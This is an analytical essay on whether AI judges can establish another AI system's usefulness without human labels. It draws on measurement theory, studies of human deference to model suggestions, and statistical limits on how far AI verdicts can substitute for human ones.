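# Can an AI system reliably judge another AI's capability when the only criterion is usefulness to humans?

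## The question and the argument for answering no

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how well it does what people want. Until recently, people did the final judging. A bank would compare its fraud-detection model's output with its fraud analysts' verdicts, and a hospital would compare a diagnostic model with its doctors. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Chip Huyen (2025) writes that this no longer works everywhere, because experts are often too slow or too expensive and because AI systems have overtaken them on some tasks. Many developers now use AI systems to judge other AI systems. Huyen reports that AI judges already carried out 58 percent of the evaluations on LangChain's platform in 2023. LangChain makes tools for building AI applications.

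Some abilities can be judged without reference to people, as when one machine checks another's multiplication. But much of what people call capability in an AI system is its usefulness to people. If usefulness is the only criterion, can an AI system establish how capable another one is, or can it only guess what people would say? The argument that it can only guess draws on measurement theory, theoretical computer science and an essay about value judgments, and no single author makes the whole argument.

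### Candidates, judges and three kinds of usefulness

The candidate is the AI system whose capability is being judged. An AI judge is an AI system that scores the candidate's outputs or compares them with another system's. A human label is a person's verdict on one output, or a measured effect of that output on a person, and evaluators treat it as the truth about the output. Two judges' agreement rate is the share of cases in which they give the same verdict. Huyen reports that on MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbot answers, the language model GPT-4 agreed with human raters in 85 percent of cases, while the raters agreed with one another in 81 percent. Certifying a candidate means establishing its capability without any further human labels, which is a stronger requirement than agreeing with people often.

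Usefulness can mean three things: approval, acceptance or outcome. Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI system to draft a supply contract with a flour mill. The draft wins approval if she reads it and likes it, and acceptance if a competent commercial lawyer would sign off on it. It achieves a good outcome if the mill misses its deliveries two years later, the contract holds up before an arbitrator and the bakery recovers its losses. Any of these can happen without the others. A confident draft in plain English may delight the owner and alarm the lawyer, and a draft that any lawyer would pass may still fail because of a clause nobody thought about.

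Researchers have measured such gaps. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of how AI systems explain themselves to users, compared people's satisfaction with an explanation to their scores on a later test of the concept. The two were only weakly related, and people reported satisfaction even with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but little that a user can apply. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) separates satisfaction from perceived accuracy. A user may recognise that a definite answer could be wrong and still prefer it to a refusal. Approval can also miss differences that other tests detect. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), users of the three leading consumer chat assistants reported statistically indistinguishable satisfaction, while the assistants' places on capability leaderboards kept changing. Anyone who equates usefulness with approval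 has to call those three assistants equally capable.

A score is valid when it reflects the kind of usefulness someone had in mind, as they defined it, and reliable when repeating the measurement gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from political science with four levels: a loose background concept, a precise definition of it, a procedure for measuring it, and the resulting scores. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with AI judges, treats the judge as the third level, the measuring procedure. In the bakery's case, "a good contract" is the loose concept, "a commercial lawyer would sign it" is one possible definition, and an AI judge's eight out of ten is a score. Someone has to choose the definition before the judge can do anything useful.

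A judge can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording. Others changed the right answer, for instance by extending a result about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators, not models, decided which edits changed the right answer. At a comparable setting, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5 percent of the edits that changed only the wording, but changed it for only 31.9 percent of the edits that changed the right answer.

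Chen and colleagues also found that simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 reached 85 percent. Some of GPT-4's agreement with humans may therefore come from features such as length and layout, which a judge can detect without understanding what makes an answer good.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument for answering no runs as follows.

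1. Capability, on the criterion at issue, means usefulness to people.
2. Whether an output is useful depends on facts about people: what they want, what they already know, what they do with the output and what happens to them afterwards.
3. An AI judge has information about those facts only through what it learned from past human data.
4. A new candidate may produce outputs of a kind that those data do not cover.
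5. So the AI judge's verdict on a new candidate is a forecast of the human verdict, and not a certificate.

Usefulness depends on facts about people, so a judge that reads only the output should do measurably worse at predicting it. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) tested this on AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above their results. Automatic scores of an overview's quality correlated only weakly with users' reported satisfaction. A method that also used data on users' behaviour predicted satisfaction better than any method restricted to the query and the overview.

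*UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience, asks models to read a conversation and predict whether the user was satisfied. One of its prompts tells the model to begin by inferring the user's expertise, goal and emotional state, which a judge of usefulness also has to infer. When users were dissatisfied, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right answer 50.3 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 61.5 percent at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 42.1 to 49.3 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results don't show the best an AI judge can do today. The gain from extra reasoning also suggests that some of the errors came from a lack of skill rather than missing facts about the user.

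One could object that an AI judge does not have to depend on past data, because it can collect new data. It could interview the bakery owner, send the draft to ten lawyers, or run a trial in which only some users get the candidate's help. This is true, and it matters in practice because an AI system can then do most of the labour of an evaluation. But each of these activities gathers fresh human labels, which a certificate, as defined above, has to do without. On this argument, AI systems can conduct evaluations, but they still need people as the source of the evidence.

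The argument depends mostly on the premise about new kinds of output. If next year's candidate writes contracts much like this year's, an AI judge with a good record on this year's contracts will probably do well on next year's too, and it matters little that its verdict is a forecast. But if the candidate does something unfamiliar, such as dividing risk between baker and mill in a way no lawyer has used before, the result may be brilliant or unenforceable, and old verdicts on familiar contracts give little help in telling which.

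*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) describes how to compare two models with fewer human labels by adding an AI judge's verdicts. The method is suitable as long as the judge is equally accurate on both models' outputs. There is reason to doubt this when one model is new and the other is an older one whose style is common in the judge's training data. The direct way to check is to collect human labels for both models' outputs.

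Some tasks avoid these difficulties because they have a verification shortcut, a way of checking an output that takes far less skill than producing it. Huyen gives the example of a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Anyone can run it on 15 and 20 and see whether it returns 5. A proof checker does something similar for mathematics. These shortcuts establish that an output is correct, which is a large part of being useful and sometimes nearly all of it, but people may not need a program even if it is correct.

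Where no such check exists, a developer has to choose a model to act as judge. Huyen points out that if a judge must be stronger than the model it judges, the strongest model has no eligible judge. She leaves open whether a weaker judge will do. Many teams already use cheaper models to judge more expensive ones, and people who cannot write a song can still tell whether they like one. The song comparison is slightly misleading, though, because a listener who likes a song is reporting her own approval, which an AI judge scoring it on her behalf cannot do.

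### Defining usefulness and estimating it

The argument can confuse the claim that an AI system cannot define usefulness with the claim that it cannot estimate usefulness reliably. The first claim holds because people's wants and interests determine what is useful, so a contract that ruins the bakery is bad even if an AI system judges it good. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a thermometer estimates temperature very well without defining it.

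Philosophers of measurement have disagreed about this for a century. Operationalists held that a concept such as length or temperature means no more than the operations by which people measure it. Realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes them, hold that measurement estimates a property that exists independently of the method. Realists have a strong point about error, because an instrument that defined the quantity could never be wrong, and it would be hard to explain what scientists do when they try to make their measurements more accurate. The encyclopedia's entry on operationalism reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism as extreme and outmoded.

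Even measuring temperature may depend on a human choice. Ernst Mach observed in 1896 that thermometric fluids expand at different rates, so two temperature intervals that are equal on a mercury thermometer may be unequal on an alcohol one. In his view, there was no correct answer about whether the intervals were equal until people had chosen a standard fluid. Usefulness requires a similar choice, because people have to decide whether they mean approval, acceptance or outcome, over what period, and for whom. Once they have decided, an AI judge can be right or wrong, and it can be right very often.

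The thermometer comparison slightly favours the sceptic, because a thermometer has to be calibrated against known temperatures, and its readings deserve less trust outside the range that was checked. An AI judge is calibrated against human labels on certain kinds of output. The fact that a machine cannot define usefulness does not tell us how accurate the judge will be on other kinds, which has to be tested and will differ from task to task.

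Another reason not to dismiss an AI's judgment as only a forecast is that people also forecast when they judge what is useful to someone else. The lawyer who approves the bakery's contract is predicting how an arbitrator will read it. When the owner says she likes the draft, she is an authority on little beyond her own approval. She is also guessing about the outcome, probably less accurately than the lawyer.

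Medicine has unusually good data on how well people make such forecasts. When a patient can no longer decide about treatment, doctors commonly ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical emergencies and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy either.

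Shalowitz and colleagues then wrote a crude rule about the average American that uses no knowledge of the individual patient. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule matched the patient's choice in 78.5 percent of cases. The surrogates, who were spouses and children with decades of acquaintance, matched it in 78.4 percent.

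AI systems have since been tested on the same task. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that an early prototype predicted patients' preferences with a mean accuracy of up to 70.6 percent, similar to typical estimates for human surrogates. Those estimates come from the literature, not a head-to-head test, so the small difference from 68 percent is not meaningful. They also cite a study in which a language model, personalised with interview data, predicted people's attitudes and preferences almost as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. That consistency is a practical ceiling on accuracy, because a forecaster can hardly match people's answers more often than they do themselves.

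Critics had objected that nobody could fully validate such a predictor. Earp and colleagues agree, but say the same is true of every predictor, human or artificial. An unconscious patient cannot confirm what she wants. She may die without waking, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her wishes. They propose comparing the available methods on people who can still speak for themselves and using whichever does best.

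This seems the right standard for AI judges generally. The fact that an AI judge forecasts is an objection only if someone else can do better than forecast, and often nobody can. But the medical studies also show that the comparison depends on human labels. Researchers could compute 68 percent and 78.5 percent only because patients had filled in the answers. Without those answers, the relative, the rule and the AI prototype would still each make predictions, but nobody would know how accurate they were.

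### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

The closest thing to a formal statement of the argument is in *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023), which proposes that a claim about a model's intelligence has no meaning until someone names the evaluator. The idea comes from the theory of pseudorandomness in theoretical computer science, where a process is random enough for a given observer if that observer can't tell its behaviour from true chance. The same coin toss can be random enough for an opponent who merely watches it, but not for one with sensors trained on the coin and a computer that can work out how it will land before he has to call.

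Their definitions carry this over to capabilities. A model $g$ takes a query and returns a response. A capability, written $\mu$, is a distribution over queries and acceptable responses, and one can picture it as an ideal respondent. An evaluator $e$ faces a closed box that contains either the model or the ideal respondent. It sends in a series of queries, each of which may depend on the earlier replies, and ends by accepting or rejecting what is in the box. The distinction between model and capability is the gap between two probabilities:

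$$\mathrm{dist}_e(g,\mu)=\bigl|\Pr[e\text{ accepts }g]-\Pr[e\text{ accepts }\mu]\bigr|$$

The distinction is the difference between how often the evaluator accepts the ideal respondent and how often it accepts the model. If it accepts the ideal respondent 95 percent of the time and the model 90 percent, the distinction is 0.05. When the distinction is no greater than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, the evaluator cannot tell the two apart at that tolerance.

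Murty and colleagues define pseudointelligence as a property of a learner rather than of a single model, because they regard intelligence as the ability to acquire capabilities. A learner receives $m$ examples of a capability and produces a model. A second learner receives $n$ other examples of the same capability and produces an evaluator for it. The first learner is pseudointelligent with respect to that class of evaluators if, for every capability under consideration, the evaluator distinguishes the model from the real capability by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure. A developer who puts more resources into the model should therefore put more into the evaluator as well, because passing a weak evaluator doesn't show that the model has the capability.

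Applying this to usefulness requires a source for $\mu$. If the acceptable responses are those that people find useful, then the examples both learners receive are human labels, and the framework does not supply these labels or a substitute.

In a footnote, Murty and colleagues describe what goes wrong when a model grades itself. They consider an evaluator built from a model that answers yes-or-no questions. The evaluator picks a question, puts it to the system being judged, and accepts only if the reply matches the model's own answer. If the model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions, this evaluator still gives it 100 percent, because the model always agrees with itself. The model would also get 100 percent if it were wrong on all 1,000.

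The same evaluator accepts the ideal respondent's answers on only 700 questions and rejects them on the 300 where the model errs. By the formula above, the distinction is $|1-0.7|=0.3$, so the evaluator does tell the two apart, but it scores the model higher. A developer who looks only at the model's pass rate sees a perfect score. To find the fault, the developer must also submit correct answers and see them rejected, and when the criterion is usefulness, those answers have to come from people.

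Murty and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation cannot support a claim of intelligence if the evaluator derives directly from the trained model. Their framework requires the evaluator's learner to get its own independent examples. They accept that self-evaluation may serve other purposes, such as helping human evaluators.

The paper gives the argument terms more than a proof. It establishes no bounds, and Murty and colleagues leave for future work how many examples an evaluator needs relative to the number the model had. They also say that the framework leaves out how people use a model in the real world, which is where outcomes occur. The paper does not rule out a good AI judge, because an AI judge that learned from its own independent sample of human verdicts is the kind of evaluator it describes. A separate theorem addresses whether a judge no better than the candidate can save much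 human labelling.

### When people defer to the judge

An evaluator built from a model agrees with the model by construction. Matt Prewitt's *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (2024) describes how human evaluators could come to agree with AI systems by habit. Developers train AI systems to predict how people will answer questions about truth, beauty and morality, and the predictions improve. Thinking hard about these questions takes energy, so people begin to rely on the predictions. Their own answers then move towards the AI system's, and measured agreement rises, perhaps very fast, without any further improvement in the technology. The same mechanism applies to any judgment about what is good for people.

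Agreement between an AI judge and people can rise without the judge improving. Suppose the judge agrees with a group of people on 70 contracts out of 100. The people then start looking at its verdict before giving their own, and they adopt its view on 20 of the 30 disputed contracts. Agreement is now 90 percent, with the same judge and the same contracts.

Jaron Lanier made an earlier version of this point in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay on the website Edge. In the Turing test, a person converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. If the machine passes, Lanier wrote, it may have become more intelligent, or the person may have become less so. In his example, people borrow money they do not need because credit-scoring software rewards it, and so make the software look clever.

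Prewitt contrasts this with chess, where players are right to learn from engines and defer to them because the rules determine who wins and the engines win. No such rules settle whether a value judgment is right, so people who let an AI system shape their judgment would have no sure way to tell whether they were improving, like students of a chess engine, or getting worse, like followers of a demagogue.

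Experiments have since produced the effect on a small scale. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a study in which 410 people labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main part used conversations from New York about vaccination, and annotators marked, for example, whether a speaker had mentioned mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if three of them chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a language model, which they were free to ignore. The model was then scored against the human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses right labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, but the same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.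 For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

Annotators who saw the model's suggestions felt more confident and agreed with one another far more. In the version of the task that highlighted the suggestions in advance, all five annotators backed 38 percent of the model's labels, compared with 8 percent without help. A researcher would normally take such agreement as a sign of sound data, but the labels themselves had also changed. People with text suggestions found 19 excerpts in which a speaker based the vaccine decision on data, compared with 4 for people who worked alone.

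The suggestions may have taught the annotators something, in which case the 19 excerpts are the better count. Schroeder and colleagues allow that suggestions may help newcomers learn a complex task, and the scores don't rule this out. But Prewitt's difficulty arises here on a small scale, because the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 would look the same whether the annotators had learned or had only deferred to the suggestions. They were also paid crowd workers on a task with no single right answer, and may be easier to sway than specialists. However, *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar shift among expert annotators, whose agreement with a model's labels was 43.9 percent when they worked unaided and 71.5 percent when they saw its suggestions.

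The design of these studies suggests a reply to Prewitt. Both collected labels from people who worked without the model's suggestions, and those labels showed that the agreement was inflated. An organisation that relies on an AI judge can make this check permanent by withholding the judge's verdict from a random share of its human reviewers and computing the agreement rate against those reviewers alone. Prewitt's own remedy has the same aim on a larger scale. Prewitt proposes a culture in which enough people keep their thinking independent of AI suggestions that measured performance on value questions levels off near the human level, rather than soaring because people have adopted those suggestions.

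The reply works against deference within a single task, but it is weaker against habitual deference. An annotator in a control group works without the model's suggestions for only half an hour or so. If she has absorbed the standards of AI systems in general over several years, withholding one verdict from her will not restore what she would otherwise have thought.

Independence also does not guarantee that people have a judgment to sample. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns of "non-attitudes", answers people give to questions they have no real view on, and argues that an AI judge's high agreement with such answers is meaningless. It recommends testing whether people's answers change when the question is framed differently. Chehbouni and colleagues add that researchers often fail to settle what they are asking. Among studies that use one well-known set of human ratings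 of text summaries, they found one AI judge whose instructions confused "fluency" with the absence of a speech disorder and another that was given no definition of fluency.

Deference threatens some kinds of usefulness more than others. It can corrupt approval directly, because approval consists of what people say they like, and it can corrupt acceptance if lawyers come to sign whatever an AI judge has passed. It affects outcomes much less, because whether the bakery gets its money back when the mill stops delivering does not depend on how much people admired the draft. Prewitt's claim that measurements of AI value judgment will never be worth taking seriously is therefore too strong to apply to usefulness as a whole. But outcomes can take a long time to observe. The dispute over the flour may come years after the drafting, when the system that wrote the contract is long out of use and people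 need to judge its successor.

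## A judge no better than the model it judges

The bakery owner cannot wait two years for a dispute with the mill before she chooses an AI system to draft her contracts. She could pay lawyers to read sample drafts, which is slow and expensive, or have an AI judge read thousands of them for very little money. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that an AI judge can replace at most half of the human verdicts otherwise needed if it is no better at judging than the candidate is at its task.

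In their setup every output has a human label $s$, which is 1 if the output is good and 0 if it is bad, and a verdict $\tilde s$ from the AI judge on the same scale. Three numbers describe how these relate. The candidate's true score $b$ is the share of its outputs that are good. The judge passes a share $p$ of the good outputs and rejects a share $q$ of the bad ones. The other quantities follow:

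$$\text{judge's score}=bp+(1-b)(1-q)$$

$$\text{judge bias}=(1-b)(1-q)-b(1-p)$$

$$\text{agreement rate}=bp+(1-b)q$$

Judge bias is the share of outputs the judge wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly rejects. The two kinds of error offset each other in the bias, but both lower the agreement rate. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 5 of 100 contracts and wrongly rejects 5 others has a bias of zero and an agreement rate of 90 percent.

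### How an accurate judge can rank candidates backwards

A judge's bias can depend on the candidate, and this can distort the ranking. A constant bias would do little harm, because it would raise or lower every candidate's score equally.

A judge that uses its own answers as the answer key can rank the better candidate lower. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Candidate A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and candidate B is right on those 80 and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Both get 80 marks on the questions the judge got right. On the other 20 the key is wrong, and because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, a candidate gets a mark for every mistake. A makes 15 mistakes and B makes 5, so the judge gives A 95 and B 85. It would give a perfect candidate 80 and a copy of itself 100.

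The judge agrees with the truth on 80 of 100 questions for both candidates, so the reversal can't be detected from the agreement rate. Its bias is +10 points for A and −10 for B. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order reverses completely whenever every candidate gets right everything the judge gets right. That is an extreme case, but they cite earlier work on image classifiers and similar systems suggesting that a better classifier usually gets right most of what a worse one gets right.

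The effect is weaker when a question has more than two possible answers, because two models can be wrong in different ways, but it doesn't go away. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models of July 2024 using the answers of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was right 79 percent of the time. Their ranking was far from the true one.

A judge that agrees with people at a rate of $r$ can still be biased by up to $1-r$ in either direction. GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time on MT-Bench, so it could score one candidate 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, that rate guarantees the right order only for candidates whose true scores are more than 30 points apart. Leading models usually differ by a few points, so to rank them safely on agreement alone, a developer would need a judge that agrees with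 people more than 99 percent of the time on every candidate.

High agreement isn't necessary either. Dorner and colleagues also built an artificial judge that gave the correct MMLU answer only 60 percent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It preserved the rankings almost perfectly because random mistakes affected every candidate's score about equally. Mistakes distort a ranking when they depend on which model is being judged, and a single agreement figure doesn't show whether they do.

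### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

One remedy is to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge passes 82 percent of 10,000 contracts drafted by a candidate. Lawyers read 200 other drafts by the same candidate and pass 72 percent, while the judge passes 80 percent of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on these drafts is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 contracts is 82 − 8 = 74 percent.

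Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With $N$ outputs that only the AI judge has marked and $n$ outputs that both the judge and people have marked, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j}\,(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average score and the second is the correction. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the second term measures whatever bias there is. Its precision is another matter:

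$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

Another million AI verdicts would make the first part of the variance negligible, but only more human verdicts, or a judge that follows them more closely, can reduce the second. With a poor judge, the second part may exceed the variance of a plain average of the lawyers' verdicts, so practitioners use a weighted mix of the corrected estimate and that average.

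With the best weights and unlimited AI verdicts, $n$ human labels give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better in this binary setting if it treats the judge as a black box. Their main theorem shows that $\rho^2\le 0.5$ if the agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the candidate's true score. Under those conditions, even unlimited AI verdicts can at most double the effective number of human labels.

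A typical case falls well short of twice. Let the candidate's true score be 0.9, and let the judge be right 85 percent of the time on good and bad outputs alike. The judge's score is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so without correction it understates the candidate by 12 points. The covariance of the verdicts is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.063, which gives

$$\rho^2=\frac{0.063^2}{(0.9\times0.1)(0.78\times0.22)}\approx0.26$$

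and 1/(1 − 0.26) is about 1.35. A hundred lawyers' verdicts then do the work of 135.

The judge is right 85 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are bad, and the judge rejects 85 of those along with 135 good ones. Only 39 percent of its rejections are correct, so a rejection is fairly weak evidence that a draft is bad. The limit of two can be approached only when nearly all outputs are good and the judge catches every bad one while wrongly rejecting an equal number of good ones. In the reversal example, the correlation is so weak that the correction is worth only about 1 percent more human labels. Dorner and colleagues put the limit at 1.125 for candidates that are right whenever the judge is right.

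Agreement gives no guarantee of any gain at all. A judge that passes nine drafts in ten at random, without reading them, would agree with the lawyers on 82 percent of this candidate's drafts and have an average bias of zero, and its verdicts would be worthless. (Researchers therefore often report agreement after subtracting what chance would produce.)

The table applies the same formula to other cases, again with a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Each entry is the factor by which the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels.

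| Candidate's true score | Judge right 85% of the time | Judge right 95% | Judge right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.97 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

Down each column, the candidates improve while the judge stays the same. A judge that nearly halves the lawyers' work on a mediocre drafting system saves about a tenth of it on an excellent one. A score near 1 takes fewer labels to estimate to within a given number of points, but the gaps between excellent candidates are also small, and evaluators usually want to measure those gaps.

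### The experiments, and a judge with an easier task

Dorner and colleagues computed the same factor for real models. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, it was often far below two and reached two or more only when strong judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supplied expert and GPT-4 verdicts on six chatbots' open-ended answers to MT-Bench. The factor sometimes came close to two on this data but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

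Letting Llama 3.1 405B give a probability for each answer instead of a single verdict raised the factor every time, though it stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Splitting MMLU by subject also helped somewhat. When Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in 6 of the 57 subjects.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the MT-Bench ones from 2023, so the measured factors describe systems nobody would now use as judges. The theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved. A stronger judge avoids the limit only if it is better than the models it judges, and the newest of those have improved too.

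The theorem assumes that the judge is right no more often than the candidate succeeds. On yes/no questions, answering and marking take the same skill, so a judge that is worse at answering is also worse at marking. But writing a contract and assessing one take different skills. A model that writes sound contracts 60 percent of the time might recognise a sound one 95 percent of the time, and then the assumption fails. If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the candidate's mistakes, Dorner and colleagues' ceiling rises from 2 to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with a tenth of the candidate's error rate could cut the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 20. They expect such an advantage where judging is much easier than doing the task, such as when a program can check the result, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialist judge.

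The theorem limits how much human labeling an AI judge can save under a stated condition, but it doesn't show that AI judges are useless. An evaluator can check whether the condition holds for each task, though the check requires human labels because the agreement rate and the true score both depend on them. The theorem applies to any cheap evaluator, and Dorner and colleagues point out that poorly instructed crowd workers standing in for experts face the same limit.

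### Assuming the judge's error rates

The factor-of-two limit arises because the evaluator has to learn the judge's error rates from the same few human labels. It would disappear if the evaluator already knew those rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) works out this ideal case. Each AI verdict is then worth $\rho^2$ of a human label, so for the judge in the worked case, 10,000 AI verdicts would be worth about 2,600 lawyers' verdicts.

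However, a mistake about the judge's error rate can badly distort the estimate. That judge rejects 22 percent of the candidate's drafts, while 10 percent of all the drafts are actually bad. Suppose the evaluator believes that the judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of good drafts, when the real figure is 15 percent. From the AI verdicts alone, the evaluator would conclude that 16 percent of the drafts are bad. If the evaluator believed the figure was 20 percent, the estimate would be 3 percent. More AI verdicts would make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, mistakes about this rate do the most damage.

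Their more modest practical method uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate, then searches within those ranges for the best estimate. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with existing methods, and by up to about 30 percent when the method allowed the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence. The gains were largest where human labels were scarce. They are worth having, but they don't cut the human labeling needed by an order of magnitude.

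In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who only needs to show that a failure rate is below some limit. They convert that limit into a threshold for the share of outputs the judge flags. If the limit is 10 percent and the judge flags 85 percent of bad outputs and 15 percent of good ones, the candidate passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than 22 percent of its outputs. The required margin includes an allowance for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which are estimated from a small human-labelled set. With 100 human labels and 10,000 AI verdicts, every practical method they tried did noticeably worse than a test given the true rates. Feng and colleagues call the procedure certification, but it needs human labels for the candidate, so it isn't a certificate in the sense used in the argument above.

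A judge's error rates can differ between candidates, so rates measured on one may not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with two small models as candidates. He measured the judge's quality as the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. In biology, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one candidate's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both candidates in that subject led to a confident conclusion that the better candidate was worse. In mathematics, the judges' quality differed less between the candidates, and the estimates were more reliable. Evaluators need human labels for each candidate to find out whether they can reuse the error rates, so the judge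 saves them less human labelling than they hoped.

Other methods try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, from the AI judge's verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows why the verdicts alone can't separate this bias from real differences in quality. In the usual model, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends on each answer's quality plus a bonus for length. If every long answer were a little better and the bonus correspondingly smaller, the judge would make the same choices, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. A "debiased" ranking therefore depends on the assumption that length and quality are unrelated, and the correction made results worse on two of the datasets tested.

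Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. An evaluator can use a small set of trusted labels to test whether the correction helps, or can show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. The second isolates the judge's preference for elaboration without needing people to rate quality, but it assumes that the extra wording doesn't help the reader, which is a judgment about people. They also found that this preference was strong in cheap judges and absent in the leading ones they tested, so this particular fault may matter less as judges improve.

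### Judges that make the same mistakes

In the reversal example, A gets undeserved marks because it shares the judge's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question with three wrong options wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed.

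Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overrated candidates weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated stronger candidates because it could not reward right answers it had missed. The reversal example's pattern therefore also appears in real data. The overrating was worst for candidates from the judge's own company, so a kind of favouritism can arise without any preference for a familiar style.

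Researchers have also found that models rate their own writing above that of others, a tendency known as self-preference. Evaluators commonly guard against this by using a judge from another model family, or more elaborately, a mixed panel. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how much a panel's makeup affects its verdicts. Panels with one judge from the same family as a candidate chose a different winner from a balanced panel of four judges in 18.5 percent of pairwise comparisons. Panels drawn entirely from the Gemma family differed from the balanced panel in 58.3 percent.

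A balanced panel still can't provide as many independent opinions as it has members. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and its best member on 71.8 percent, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even with access to the right answers.

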